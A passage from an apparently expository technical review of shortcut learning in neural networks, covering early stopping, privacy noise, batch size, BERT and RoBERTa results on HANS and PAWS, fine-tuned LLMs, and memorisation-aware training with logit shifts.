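| MultiNLI | 21.3 points | −0.3 points | None |

"Memorisation" therefore describes the late fit well on MultiNLI and fairly well on CelebA, but it describes less than half of the late fit on Waterbirds. The estimate is rough because the early training accuracies are probably too low. After one epoch on Waterbirds, average accuracy was 86.2% on the training set and 93.8% on the test set, which suggests that the training figure was averaged over the epoch, while the network was still improving.

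The part that carried over has at least two explanations. The network may have gone on learning the core feature slowly, as the linear models do. It may also, as in Feldman and Zhang's experiments on CIFAR-100, have memorised details that recur in similar test images, such as the markings of one species of gull. Accuracy on a whole group can't distinguish between these explanations.

Stopping standard training after one epoch lowers worst-group accuracy by 53 points on Waterbirds and 16 on CelebA. A network that fits its counter-examples partly by memorising them still does better on new counter-examples than one that hasn't fitted them. With group DRO, early stopping helps instead. The early-stopped networks already classify most counter-examples correctly, and full training lowers worst-group accuracy by 9 to 47 points.

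### Choosing when to stop

One epoch and three epochs were fixed in advance in these experiments. More often, researchers save the network after every epoch, test each saved copy on a validation set and keep the best. Which copy is best depends on the measure, because small groups hardly affect the average. Suppose that 5% of a validation set are counter-examples:

| Saved network | Accuracy on majority examples | Accuracy on counter-examples | Average accuracy |
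|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 5 | 99% | 40% | 96.05% |
| Epoch 20 | 96% | 80% | 95.20% |

Early stopping picks epoch 5 if it uses average accuracy and epoch 20 if it uses accuracy on counter-examples. In the average, a one-point loss on the majority cancels a 19-point gain on the counter-examples. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training set, so in a validation set with the same mix, raising accuracy on them from 0% to 100% wouldn't make up for a one-point fall on all the other images.

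Idrissi and colleagues concluded that group labels matter more for selecting a model than for training it. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) reports gains, mainly on the worst group, from stopping at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

Worst-group accuracy is a noisy guide, though, because it depends on few examples. Sagawa and colleagues set aside a fifth of the Waterbirds training photographs for validation and placed the birds equally often on both backgrounds. With the same mix as in training, this set would have contained only about 14 waterbirds on land, so a single image would have changed that group's accuracy by seven percentage points. They warn that tuning would be harder with such a set. Most users of these methods can't paste their examples onto new backgrounds, so they have to tune with a set like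 that.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) allows for this noise. Its method trains in successive rounds and ends when worst-group validation accuracy falls below the best so far by more than

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is an accuracy and n is the size of the worst group. For a group as small as the 182 blond men in CelebA's validation set and an accuracy of 85%, the threshold is 5.2 points, so the rule ignores any smaller drop.

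The same method can work without group labels by using the network's own estimate of each example's group. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) tests labelled groups, inferred groups and average accuracy as stopping criteria. Inferred groups are useful only if they roughly match the real ones, and errors in them affect both training and the choice of stopping epoch.

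### Privacy noise

A weight penalty limits a network's overall fit, whereas methods from data privacy limit the influence of each example, which is closer to the definition of memorisation. In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) applied these methods to shortcuts.

A training method is *differentially private* if adding or removing one example hardly changes the probability of any outcome. In the usual definition, the probability can grow by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small constant δ, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The standard method is DP-SGD, a version of gradient descent which shortens any example's gradient longer than a fixed limit and adds random noise to the average gradient of each batch. This prevents an unusual image from producing the large, specific weight changes needed to memorise it.

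Kulynych and colleagues proved that the expected difference between training and test accuracy is at most

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

and that this limit also holds within each group, however small. With a negligible δ, it is 5 points for ε = 0.1, 46 points for ε = 1 and 76 points for ε = 2. Their CelebA comparisons used values of ε between 2 and 12, for which the guarantee is too weak to explain the small gaps they observed.

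They trained networks on CelebA for 50 epochs without a weight penalty or early stopping, and combined DP-SGD with balanced sampling of the groups. For blond men, the accuracies were:

| Training method | Ordinary sampling: training | Ordinary sampling: test | Balanced sampling: training | Balanced sampling: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 99% | 42% | 100% | 38% |
| DP-SGD | 41% | 29% | 96% | 85% |

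This is the same interaction as with group DRO. With privacy noise alone, the model failed to fit most of the blond men in the training set, and with balanced sampling alone, it memorised them. With both, it classified 85% of the 180 blond men in the test set correctly, with a standard error of about 3 points. Average test accuracy fell from about 96% to 91%.

Stronger privacy, a stronger weight penalty and fewer epochs, each tested separately, all narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group. With balanced sampling, the gap could open very early in training, and worst-group test accuracy fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch, so a fixed stopping time is risky.

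When privacy isn't needed, the noise can be added without shortening the gradients. Kulynych and colleagues compared such noise with a weight penalty for three ways of correcting group imbalance on five datasets, choosing the best epoch on a validation set each time. Noise gave the higher worst-group accuracy in 11 of the 15 comparisons. With group DRO on MultiNLI, noise reached 78.0% and the penalty 75.9%, so noise seems to suit BERT better than the penalty does. On iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, group DRO reached 56.4% with noise and 67.3% with the penalty. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

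### Noise from small batches, large steps and noisy inputs

The random batches used in ordinary training also add noise to the training steps, and smaller batches add more. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that this noise reduces reliance on a shortcut, while noise in the images increases it.

One experiment used a two-class version of Colored MNIST, in which 90% of the digits from 0 to 4 are red and 90% of those from 5 to 9 are green. One network trained on the whole dataset at every step and another on batches of 128 images. Both fitted every training image. At the end of training, the gradients of individual images still grouped mainly by colour in the first network, but mainly by digit in the second. Test accuracy was 97.10% for the first network and 98.06% for the second.

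If the test set had the same mix of colours and all the errors were on counter-examples, these figures would mean accuracies of 71% and 81% on counter-examples. The true difference is probably smaller. Smaller batches mean more weight updates per epoch, which may explain part of the difference.

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a model from evolutionary game theory. Each training example is a player with two strategies. Its gradient can strengthen mainly a part of the network that detects colour or mainly a part that detects digits. A strategy spreads if it lowers the example's own loss. When every step averages over all examples, colour dominates the average early on, so the digit strategy does little to lower an example's loss. Small batches sometimes contain mostly examples that use the digit strategy, and in those batches it does lower their loss. Under the model's assumptions,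 all examples end up using the colour strategy with full batches and the digit strategy with small ones.

Li and colleagues make the strong assumptions that the two parts of the network exist from early in training and hardly interact. They acknowledge that their random groups correspond only approximately to real batches, and their experiments cover one small dataset.

The evidence is broader for learning rates, which affect noise in a similar way because a larger step also magnifies the randomness of each batch. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on artificial shortcut datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds. Networks trained with large learning rates relied less on shortcuts and were easier to compress. The researchers attribute much of the effect to confident errors on counter-examples,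 which produce large losses.

This result complicates Sagawa and colleagues' comparison of weight penalties. They trained their strongly penalised networks with much smaller learning rates, which may have increased reliance on the shortcut. The penalty alone may therefore not explain the fall from 60.0% to 21.3% under standard training on Waterbirds.

Adding random noise to the pixels had the opposite effect. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it made the network rely more on colour, even though the noise contained no information about the label. In their model, the network can use the noise to lower its loss without learning the digit, as it can with noise inputs in the max-margin proofs. This explanation requires each image to keep the same noise throughout training. Adding fresh noise each time the network sees an image, a common form of regularisation, could well have a different effect,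 because changing noise can't help the network recognise the image.

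## Language models that learn from counter-examples when trained longer

When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI, twenty epochs of standard training were no better for the worst group than three, and with group DRO, stopping early was clearly better. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, also trained BERT on MultiNLI for twenty epochs, but accuracy on their counter-examples kept rising long after average accuracy had levelled off. They studied the shortcut of relying on words that the two sentences share, whereas Sagawa and colleagues studied negation.

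### Word overlap and the HANS test

The task in MultiNLI is *natural language inference*. Each example is a pair of sentences, a premise and then a hypothesis, and the label "entailment" means that the hypothesis follows from the premise. When every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is usually "entailment". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 such training examples with that label and 261 with another, so the shortcut of answering "entailment" is right for 89% of them.

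They built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to detect reliance on this shortcut. Take the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" with two different premises:

- "The judge was paid by the actor" entails it.
- "The actor was paid by the judge" does not.

Both premises contain every word of the hypothesis, so a network that goes by overlap answers "entailment" both times.

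HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, 1,000 from each of thirty templates, and "entailment" is the correct label for half of them. The hypothesis rearranges words from the premise in a third of the pairs, repeats an unbroken run of its words in another third, and repeats a complete clause or phrase from it in the last third. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

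A network that always follows the shortcut scores 50% on HANS, and so does one that guesses. An average accuracy A above 50% therefore gives a rough estimate of the share *c* of pairs decided by the core feature, here the structure of the sentences:

c = 2A − 1

In the first tests, BERT labelled nearly all the entailment pairs correctly but scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS, and crowd workers averaged 76%. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailment and non-entailment pairs, so their errors probably didn't come from the shortcut.

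### Twenty epochs of fine-tuning

BERT first learns to fill in missing words in a large body of text (*pretraining*), then trains on labelled examples (*fine-tuning*). Tu and colleagues compared two sizes of BERT, with 110 and 340 million parameters, and two of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. They also trained the smaller BERT from random weights. They trained each network for twenty epochs from five random seeds and kept the weights from the epoch with the best accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI validation data.

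| Network | MultiNLI | HANS | Estimated share decided by the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 0% |
| BERT-base, earlier work with shorter training | 84.0% | 53.8% | 8% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 25% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 43% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 48% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 54% |

BERT-base stopped improving on MultiNLI after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who watched only the MultiNLI score would have stopped training before most of that gain. Because the epoch was chosen by MultiNLI score, the HANS figures in the table may not be the highest each network reached.

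Tu and colleagues then tracked the examples in MultiNLI that lack entailment despite an overlap of at least 80%. The training loss on these examples took more than fifteen epochs to approach zero. Accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind rose until about epoch 10 and then stayed level, so BERT did not merely memorise the training examples. Between epochs 10 and 15, its fit to the training examples improved but held-out accuracy did not, so BERT may well have memorised some of the last examples it fitted, though this did no visible harm.

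Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, reported the two halves of HANS separately. These are their results for the pairs that rearrange words, after one epoch and after six:

| Network | Shortcut holds: 1 epoch | Shortcut holds: 6 epochs | Shortcut fails: 1 epoch | Shortcut fails: 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 97.3% | 62.0% | 3.6% | 43.5% |
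| BERT-large | 91.1% | 82.6% | 27.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.4% | 98.0% | 9.7% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.8% | 99.6% | 81.4% | 92.4% |

BERT-base's accuracy rose 40 points on pairs where the shortcut fails and dropped 35 points on pairs where it holds. Its average rose only from 50.5% to 52.8%, so after six epochs it was using the core feature to classify about 6% of the pairs. It had largely stopped using the shortcut without learning a replacement. RoBERTa-base gained 67 points on the counter-examples, lost almost nothing on the other pairs, and used the core feature to classify about 75% of them all. Longer training reduced reliance on the shortcut in all four networks, but only the three stronger ones replaced it with a method much better than guessing.

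RoBERTa-large had already reached 81.4% after one epoch. Bandel and colleagues saw other strong networks rely much more on overlap midway through the first epoch, so larger networks may go through the same stages in fewer steps. How much training counts as "longer" therefore depends on the network.

Tu and colleagues got a better result for BERT-base on the same kind of pair, an average of 75.8%. They trained for longer, and Bandel and colleagues took the median of six runs with different learning rates, but these differences may not explain the whole gap. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) does confirm that longer training helps, as training BERT-base beyond ten epochs significantly improved its HANS accuracy in every setting tested.

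### How much depends on the random seed

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times on MultiNLI for three epochs. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Accuracy on MultiNLI ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On HANS pairs where the second sentence rearranges words from the first but does not follow from it, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. On subject-object swaps, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

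Because the results vary so much, the earlier figure of 53.8% is a weak baseline for measuring the effect of longer training. The 100 runs average 56.7% over all parts of HANS, and from that baseline BERT-base gained about 6 points from longer training instead of 9. This is still almost four times the standard error of Tu and colleagues' result, if the standard deviation over their five seeds is 3.4 points. (Their paper gives 3.4 in one table and 0.2 in another for the same result.) The two groups also used different code, so the rising curve within each run is better evidence of the effect than this comparison.

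Pretraining also adds variation. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) repeated BERT's pretraining from several seeds. Two networks agreed on 88.3% of the HANS pairs without entailment when they were fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and on 81.9% when they came from different pretraining runs. BERT's results remain low and unstable in recent work. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), BERT-base with standard training scores 52.4% on HANS and 9.5%, plus or minus 9.8 points, on the pairs without entailment that rearrange words.

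### Removing the counter-examples

Tu and colleagues found 727 examples in MultiNLI that resemble the hard half of HANS because every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the premise does not entail it. They make up less than 0.2% of the 393,000 training examples. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had counted 261 with what looks like the same definition, and the papers don't explain the difference.

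To test whether such examples cause the gains, Tu and colleagues ranked the training examples without entailment by word overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with those with the most overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained networks were close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples made no difference. Pretraining alone therefore doesn't protect a network from the shortcut; the network also needs training examples in which the shortcut fails.

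The experiment is weaker evidence about how few examples are enough. The 6.4% removed is about 25,000 examples, roughly 35 times the 727 with complete overlap, so most were only partial counter-examples. Removing them also makes the shortcut more reliable, because high overlap then occurs almost only with entailment.

BERT-base scored 75.8% on the part of HANS with rearranged words, 59.1% on the part with complete clauses or phrases and 52.7% on the part with other runs of words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted 189, 58 and 14 counter-examples of these kinds, respectively, in MultiNLI. RoBERTa-base scored higher than BERT-base on each part, and its scores followed the same order. Three data points are too few to separate the effect of the number of examples from that of difficulty, but they fit the view that networks improve most where the training set contains more counter-examples.

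The number of counter-examples can also overstate the evidence for the core feature. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can fit these by learning a second shortcut, that a dropped negation means contradiction. That shortcut wouldn't help it on HANS, where none of the thirty templates depends on a negation.

### Why the paraphrase task lagged behind

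Tu and colleagues ran the same comparison on paraphrases. They trained the networks on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a set of 364,000 pairs of questions labelled by whether they mean the same thing. The shortcut is again to rely on shared words. The test set, PAWS, contains pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", which have the same words but different meanings.

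BERT-base reached 36.1% on PAWS, against 33.5% in earlier work, and RoBERTa-base reached 42.6%. BERT-base scored higher without pretraining, at 40.6%. The results of Bandel and colleagues imply that about 28% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a network that always answers "paraphrase" would score about 28%, and one that never does would score about 72%. BERT-base may therefore have scored higher without pretraining simply because it answered "paraphrase" less often.

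QQP contains 247 counter-examples like those in PAWS, about a third as many as MultiNLI has for HANS. The PAWS pattern is also harder to learn, because its sentences are longer (20.7 words on average, compared with 9.2 in HANS) and have more deeply nested grammar. When Tu and colleagues trained networks directly on 11,990 examples from each test, all of them soon reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. HANS is easy partly because its examples come from a few templates.

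Even a few hundred examples affected accuracy on this task. Training on several related datasets together with QQP raised BERT-base from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS. Removing 228 of the counter-examples in QQP lowered accuracy to 38.2%, whereas removing 228 random examples lowered it only to 44.3%. This test is more targeted than the one on MultiNLI because it removed only 0.06% of the training data and only examples with complete overlap.

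Longer training helped on PAWS too, but even the best network still misclassified most of the non-paraphrases. In the experiments of Bandel and colleagues, RoBERTa-large classified 19.0% of them correctly after one epoch and 23.9% after six. The best network, ELECTRA-large, improved from 23.9% to 42.0%.

### Does pretraining supply the features?

One reading of these results is that pretraining gives a network features such as "subject" and "object", so a few counter-examples are enough to connect those features to the label. A network without such features has to learn them from the same few examples, and memorising the examples is easier.

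The network trained from random weights fits this reading, since it saw the same counter-examples and stayed at chance on HANS. But it was also 17 points worse on MultiNLI, so it may have been too weak at the task in general. Comparing pretrained networks avoids part of this problem. RoBERTa-base, which has the same architecture as BERT-base but was pretrained on ten times as much text, beat it by 12 points on HANS and by only 3 on MultiNLI.

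Other evidence suggests that the features are present before the network uses them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen point out that the BERT model they tested is good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subject from object. Yet after fine-tuning, it scored 0% on subject-object swaps. Ravuru and Srivastava raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.58 points with a method built around retraining the last layer on balanced groups. Retraining the last layer can only reuse features that the earlier layers already compute, though the network may have learned some of them during fine-tuning.

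It is less certain how well learning from counter-examples carries over to other types of sentence. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added HANS-like examples to MultiNLI but withheld some sentence types, BERT did well on withheld sentences that begin with an adverb, such as "certainly" or "probably". But it scored 0% on withheld passive sentences with entailment, probably because the added examples included many passives without entailment and so taught it a new shortcut.

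The number of examples seems to matter even for a pretrained network. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (Tänzer, Ruder and Rei, 2021) fine-tuned BERT to recognise names of people, places and organisations in news text, after removing all but a few of the sentences that mention places. BERT needed about 25 such sentences before it recognised any new place names, and its accuracy levelled off at about 100. On biomedical text, the minimum was almost 50. With fewer sentences, BERT still did about as well on the training set, as it would if it had memorised them. Pretraining thus lowers the number of examples needed to generalise, but one or two are still not enough.

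The comparison with word overlap is loose, because a rare class is a label that rarely appears in the training data, whereas a counter-example has a familiar label in an unfamiliar setting. Tänzer and colleagues also used a learning rate five times that of Tu and colleagues.

They also corrupted up to half of the training labels and found that BERT's training had three phases. BERT first learned the general pattern, then changed little for several epochs, and then memorised the wrong labels. During the flat phase it had memorised almost none of them, and with 30% of labels corrupted its best validation score was only 0.9% below that for clean data. BERT without pretraining had no flat phase, and neither did an image network pretrained on ImageNet.

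Tänzer and colleagues conclude that the exact stopping point matters less for pretrained language models, which is true of the average score on their task. On MultiNLI, however, BERT learned from the counter-examples while its average score was flat, so the stopping point greatly affected how much it learned from them. Unlike random labels, correct counter-examples share a pattern that a network with suitable features can find during those extra epochs.

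None of this explains why longer training helped with word overlap but not with negation. The negation group is larger, with 1,521 training examples, so a shortage of counter-examples is probably not the reason. BERT already classified 66% of the group correctly after three epochs, and the low K value that Bell and colleagues found for MultiNLI suggests that something other than the shortcut causes the remaining errors.

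### Fine-tuned large language models

There is little evidence for models with billions of parameters. The 2025 and 2026 studies described here measure shortcut reliance after fine-tuning, but they don't track rare counter-examples from epoch to epoch, so they can't confirm that longer training has the same effect.

Size and pretraining haven't removed the problem. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two models on a small part of MultiNLI. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified 99.9% of HANS pairs with entailment but only 39.2% of those without. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B scored 99.2% and 45.1%. Both models scored 92% to 93% on MultiNLI, apparently with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged into one label.

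Llama averaged 69.6% on HANS, below the 77.1% of RoBERTa-large, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters but was trained on the whole dataset. Llama may have scored lower because a smaller training set contains fewer counter-examples, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell. A random tenth of MultiNLI, for instance, would contain about 73 of the 727 counter-examples.

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, came closer to the removal experiment. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MultiNLI, then trained it further on sentence pairs written by another copy of the model. In one version, they selected the pairs so that overlap occurred exactly when there was entailment. Accuracy on HANS pairs that rearrange words without entailment fell towards zero. So a model about sixty times the size of BERT-base still adopts the shortcut when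 the new data contains no counter-examples. Without this selection, the generated data included about 2,200 counter-examples among 1.8 million pairs, and training on samples of it did not consistently lower HANS accuracy.

Results on other tasks are mixed. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on arithmetic, questions about documents and instructions with constraints. They added an irrelevant feature, such as a date in the correct answer, to 10% or 90% of the training data. Accuracy often fell at 90%, but in several arithmetic settings it stayed level or rose slightly. Larger models may have been more robust, though the researchers call this inconclusive. In most of these tasks, the remaining examples lack the shortcut but don't contradict it, so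 the study provides little evidence about learning from counter-examples.

Common counter-examples don't always stop a model from relying on a shortcut. Gao and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose between five diagnoses from a written case, where some cases included an early suggestion that was right 70% of the time. The other 30% were counter-examples. In testing, the model chose correctly in 65.8% of cases without a suggestion and in 37.0% of the same cases with a misleading one. There are no figures for the model before fine-tuning, so part of this reliance on suggestions may come from earlier training.

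If the training set has no counter-examples, the missing information has to come from elsewhere. Gao and colleagues gave Llama 200 sums that fitted two rules equally well, "first number plus two" and "second number minus two". After ordinary fine-tuning, its answers matched the first rule on 65.3% of new sums where the rules disagreed and the second on 34.7%. They then changed the loss to reward the training answer after a correct hint about which number to use and penalise it after a misleading hint. Accuracy on the intended rule reached 96% to 100%, with no hint at test. On HANS, where the network has to learn much more than which of two numbers to use, the same method raised Llama's accuracy on pairs without entailment only from 39.2% to 47.5%.

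## When memorising removes the reason to learn the core feature

In Tu and colleagues' experiments, BERT's loss on the counter-examples fell slowly, and it kept learning from them for many epochs. An example changes the weights only while the network still has a loss on it, so a network that memorised those sentences early would have had little left to learn from them. Bayat and colleagues base their account of shortcut reliance on this point. They argue that a shortcut alone doesn't always lead to poor generalisation, but it does when the network can also memorise the exceptions.

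### The same data with and without noise

Each input in their data model has three parts:

- The core feature equals the label y (+1 or −1).
- The shortcut equals γ · a, where a matches y in 90% of training examples but only half of test examples. The factor γ is 5, so the shortcut input is five times as large as the core input.
- A further d inputs contain random noise with variance σ², which differs from example to example and is unrelated to the label and the shortcut.

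In the cow and camel story, the animal is the core feature, the background is the shortcut, and incidental details such as the rock in the corner are the noise. Sagawa and colleagues had already studied similar data, as had Puli and colleagues. Bayat and colleagues added a direct comparison by training on such data with and without the noise inputs.

Without noise inputs, the model learned the shortcut first because of its larger scale, and soon classified the majority examples correctly. The counter-examples still had a high loss, and the model could only fit them by relying more on the core feature. It eventually classified new examples of both kinds correctly. With noise inputs, training began in the same way, but the model then used the noise to fit the counter-examples. Its training loss fell to zero, but it failed on new counter-examples.

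Memorising a counter-example weakens the gradient that would teach the model to use the core feature. Suppose that on one counter-example the core feature adds 1 to the output for the correct label and the shortcut subtracts 3. The total is −2, which gives the correct label a probability of 12%. The gradient on the core weight is proportional to one minus this probability, or 0.88. If the model then memorises the example through noise inputs that add 6 to the output, the probability rises to 98% and the 0.88 falls to 0.02. The gradient is now about fifty times smaller, although the model relies on the shortcut as much as before.

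The same thing happened with two shortcuts instead of one. The model did no better than guessing on new examples from the smallest group when it could memorise, and generalised well when it couldn't.

### The theorem and a missing condition

Bayat and colleagues also state a theorem about a linear model trained on cross-entropy with a weight penalty λ. The number of training examples n grows without limit, λ shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/√n, and the shortcut matches the label in more than 50.1% of training examples. Under these conditions, the model fits all its training data, and its behaviour on new examples depends on the noise:

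- If σ approaches zero, the probability that the model classifies a new example by its core feature approaches 1.
- If σ stays above some fixed value, d is much larger than ln n and γ is much larger than σ√(d/m), where m is the number of majority examples, the probability that the model classifies a new example by its shortcut approaches 1.

The requirement on d is too weak for its purpose, which is to make the noise vectors of different examples almost perpendicular so that memorising one barely affects the others. The last step of the proof uses the theorem of Puli and colleagues, which requires d to be at least a constant times k · ln(3n), where k is the number of counter-examples. Bayat and colleagues leave out the factor k.

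This matters for large datasets. If 10% of a million examples are counter-examples, 1,000 noise inputs are about 70 times ln n and seem to satisfy the condition. But a linear model can't memorise 100,000 counter-examples with 1,000 noise weights, so it would have to use the core feature. Puli and colleagues also require k, the number of counter-examples, to be below n/10. The shortcut must therefore hold for more than 90% of examples, which is much stronger than 50.1% and just above the 90% in the simulation. The second half of the theorem is therefore well founded only when counter-examples are few compared with both the noise inputs and the whole dataset.

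The proof also assumes the core feature and the shortcut are free of noise, although the data model allows noise in both. It doesn't cover non-linear networks or training that stops after a limited time.

Where it applies, the theorem supports a stronger claim than the calculation with the weakened pull. If fading gradients were the only problem, the model would still move towards the core feature, only more slowly, and longer training would eventually help. But the theorem describes the solution that remains as the weight penalty approaches zero, and when the model can memorise, that solution itself relies on the shortcut.

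### Why a preference for memorising less doesn't help

Sagawa and colleagues proposed that training favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. This seems inconsistent with a model that memorises 10% of its examples. The core feature in this data model predicts every label correctly, so the proposal wrongly predicts that the model will memorise none.

The size of the weights explains the choice better. A weight of 1 on the core input gives every example a margin of 1. A weight of 0.2 on the shortcut does the same for the majority, because that input is five times as large, and adds only 0.04 to the squared norm. Each counter-example then has a margin of −1, and raising it to 1 through the noise inputs adds 4/s, where s is the squared length of its noise vector. If these vectors are perpendicular, 100 counter-examples give:

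| Solution | Squared norm, s = 1,000 | Squared norm, s = 100 | Squared norm, no noise inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut plus memorised counter-examples | 0.44 | 4.04 | Doesn't exist |

The shortcut solution is possible only because the network can memorise, since without noise inputs no such solution fits the training set. Training favours this solution because it needs smaller weights. The two accounts are consistent if "memorising less" means using smaller weights rather than fitting fewer exceptions.

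### Predictions from networks that did not see the example

If a network has memorised an example, its prediction on that example no longer shows whether it learned anything general. Predictions from a network that never trained on the example are more informative, and Bayat and colleagues use them in *memorisation-aware training* (MAT).

They obtain them with *cross-risk minimisation* (XRM), a method that Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) developed in *Discovering Environments with XRM* to find groups in unlabelled data. It randomly splits the training set in half and trains one network on each half, so each example is left out of one network's training.

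Ordinary networks would be of limited use here. On Waterbirds, they classify over half of the new examples in the smallest group correctly, so their mistakes would identify only some of the counter-examples. Pezeshki and colleagues want networks that rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible, and they get them by changing training labels. If the network that didn't see an example gives its own preferred class a probability p, the method replaces the example's label with that class with probability

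(p − 1/C) · C/(C − 1)

where C is the number of classes. With two classes this is 2p − 1, or 90% when p is 0.95 and zero when the network is undecided. A cow on sand that one network confidently labels "camel" thus usually becomes a camel in the other network's training set, which strengthens the link between sand and camels. For most majority examples the replacement changes nothing, because the predicted class is already the label.

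On Waterbirds, the changed labels belonged almost entirely to the two smallest groups. Pezeshki and colleagues choose the settings that leave the most labels changed at the end, so tuning needs no group labels. The two networks together take about as long to train as one standard network. The method worked much less well in tests without either the separate halves or the label changes.

### How memorisation-aware training shifts the loss

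A classifier computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities. Memorisation-aware training changes these logits during training:

1. **Sharpen the held-out predictions.** The method divides the held-out network's logits by a small number τ, between 0.001 and 0.1, which pushes most of its probabilities close to 0 or 1.
2. **Calibrate them.** It calculates from the training set how often each true label y occurs when the held-out prediction is z. Combining these frequencies with the sharpened predictions gives a calibrated probability for each label, p̄(y | x) = Σ p(y | z) · p(z | x), summed over the classes z.
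3. **Shift the logits.** It adds ln p̄(y | x) to the logit of each class y and computes the usual cross-entropy from the result.

Suppose the held-out networks classify the same 500 cows and 500 camels by background alone. Of the 500 images on sand, 475 show camels and 25 show cows. The calibrated probability of "cow" is therefore 0.05 for a cow on sand and 0.95 for a cow on grass.

| | Cow on grass | Cow on sand |
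|---|---|---|
| Shift of the "cow" logit relative to "camel" | +2.94 | −2.94 |
| Loss before the network has learned anything, standard training | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Loss before the network has learned anything, with the shift | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Loss when the network's own logits favour "cow" by 3, standard training | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss when the network's own logits favour "cow" by 3, with the shift | 0.003 | 0.67 |

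With the shift, a lead of 3 is barely enough for the cow on sand, and the example continues to affect the weights.

The shift also removes the background's initial advantage. At the start of standard training, each example pulls with a strength of 0.5. The 950 majority examples pull towards the shortcut and the 50 counter-examples pull away from it, for a net pull of 450. All 1,000 pull towards the core feature, for a total of 500. With the shift, each majority example pulls with a strength of 0.05 and each counter-example with 0.95, so each group's pull totals 47.5. These pulls cancel on the shortcut weight and add up to 95 on the core weight. The shift already contains all the information the background gives about the label, so learning the background as well adds nothing.

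This effect may not survive unlimited training. Bayat and colleagues compared shifting with reweighting on 100 artificial data points. Reweighting changed the path of training but not its end point, the max-margin solution, while shifting led to a different classifier. They conclude that shifting reduces the need for precise early stopping. However, the shift in that experiment grew in proportion to the weights, while the shift in memorisation-aware training is fixed. A fixed shift of 2.94 matters little once margins reach 20 or 30, for the same reason that the effect of reweighting fades. The published method also stops early, at the point with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

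### Results and baselines

In their simulation with noise inputs, the shifted loss led the model to learn the core feature and classify new counter-examples correctly. Bayat and colleagues then tested the method on four standard datasets, using group labels only in the validation set. Worst-group test accuracies were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
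| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 64.3% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| Logit correction | 90.5% | 88.1% | – | 70.3% |
| Memorisation-aware training | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% |

Two methods did better than memorisation-aware training on Waterbirds. Automatic feature reweighting retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that the network predicted poorly. Logit correction, the method most similar to memorisation-aware training, also shifts logits using a network biased towards the shortcut, but it doesn't rely on held-out predictions and it blends examples from different groups. It scored 2.4 points higher than memorisation-aware training on Waterbirds and 2.4 points lower on the other image dataset. These results don't establish that held-out predictions explain how well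 memorisation-aware training performs.

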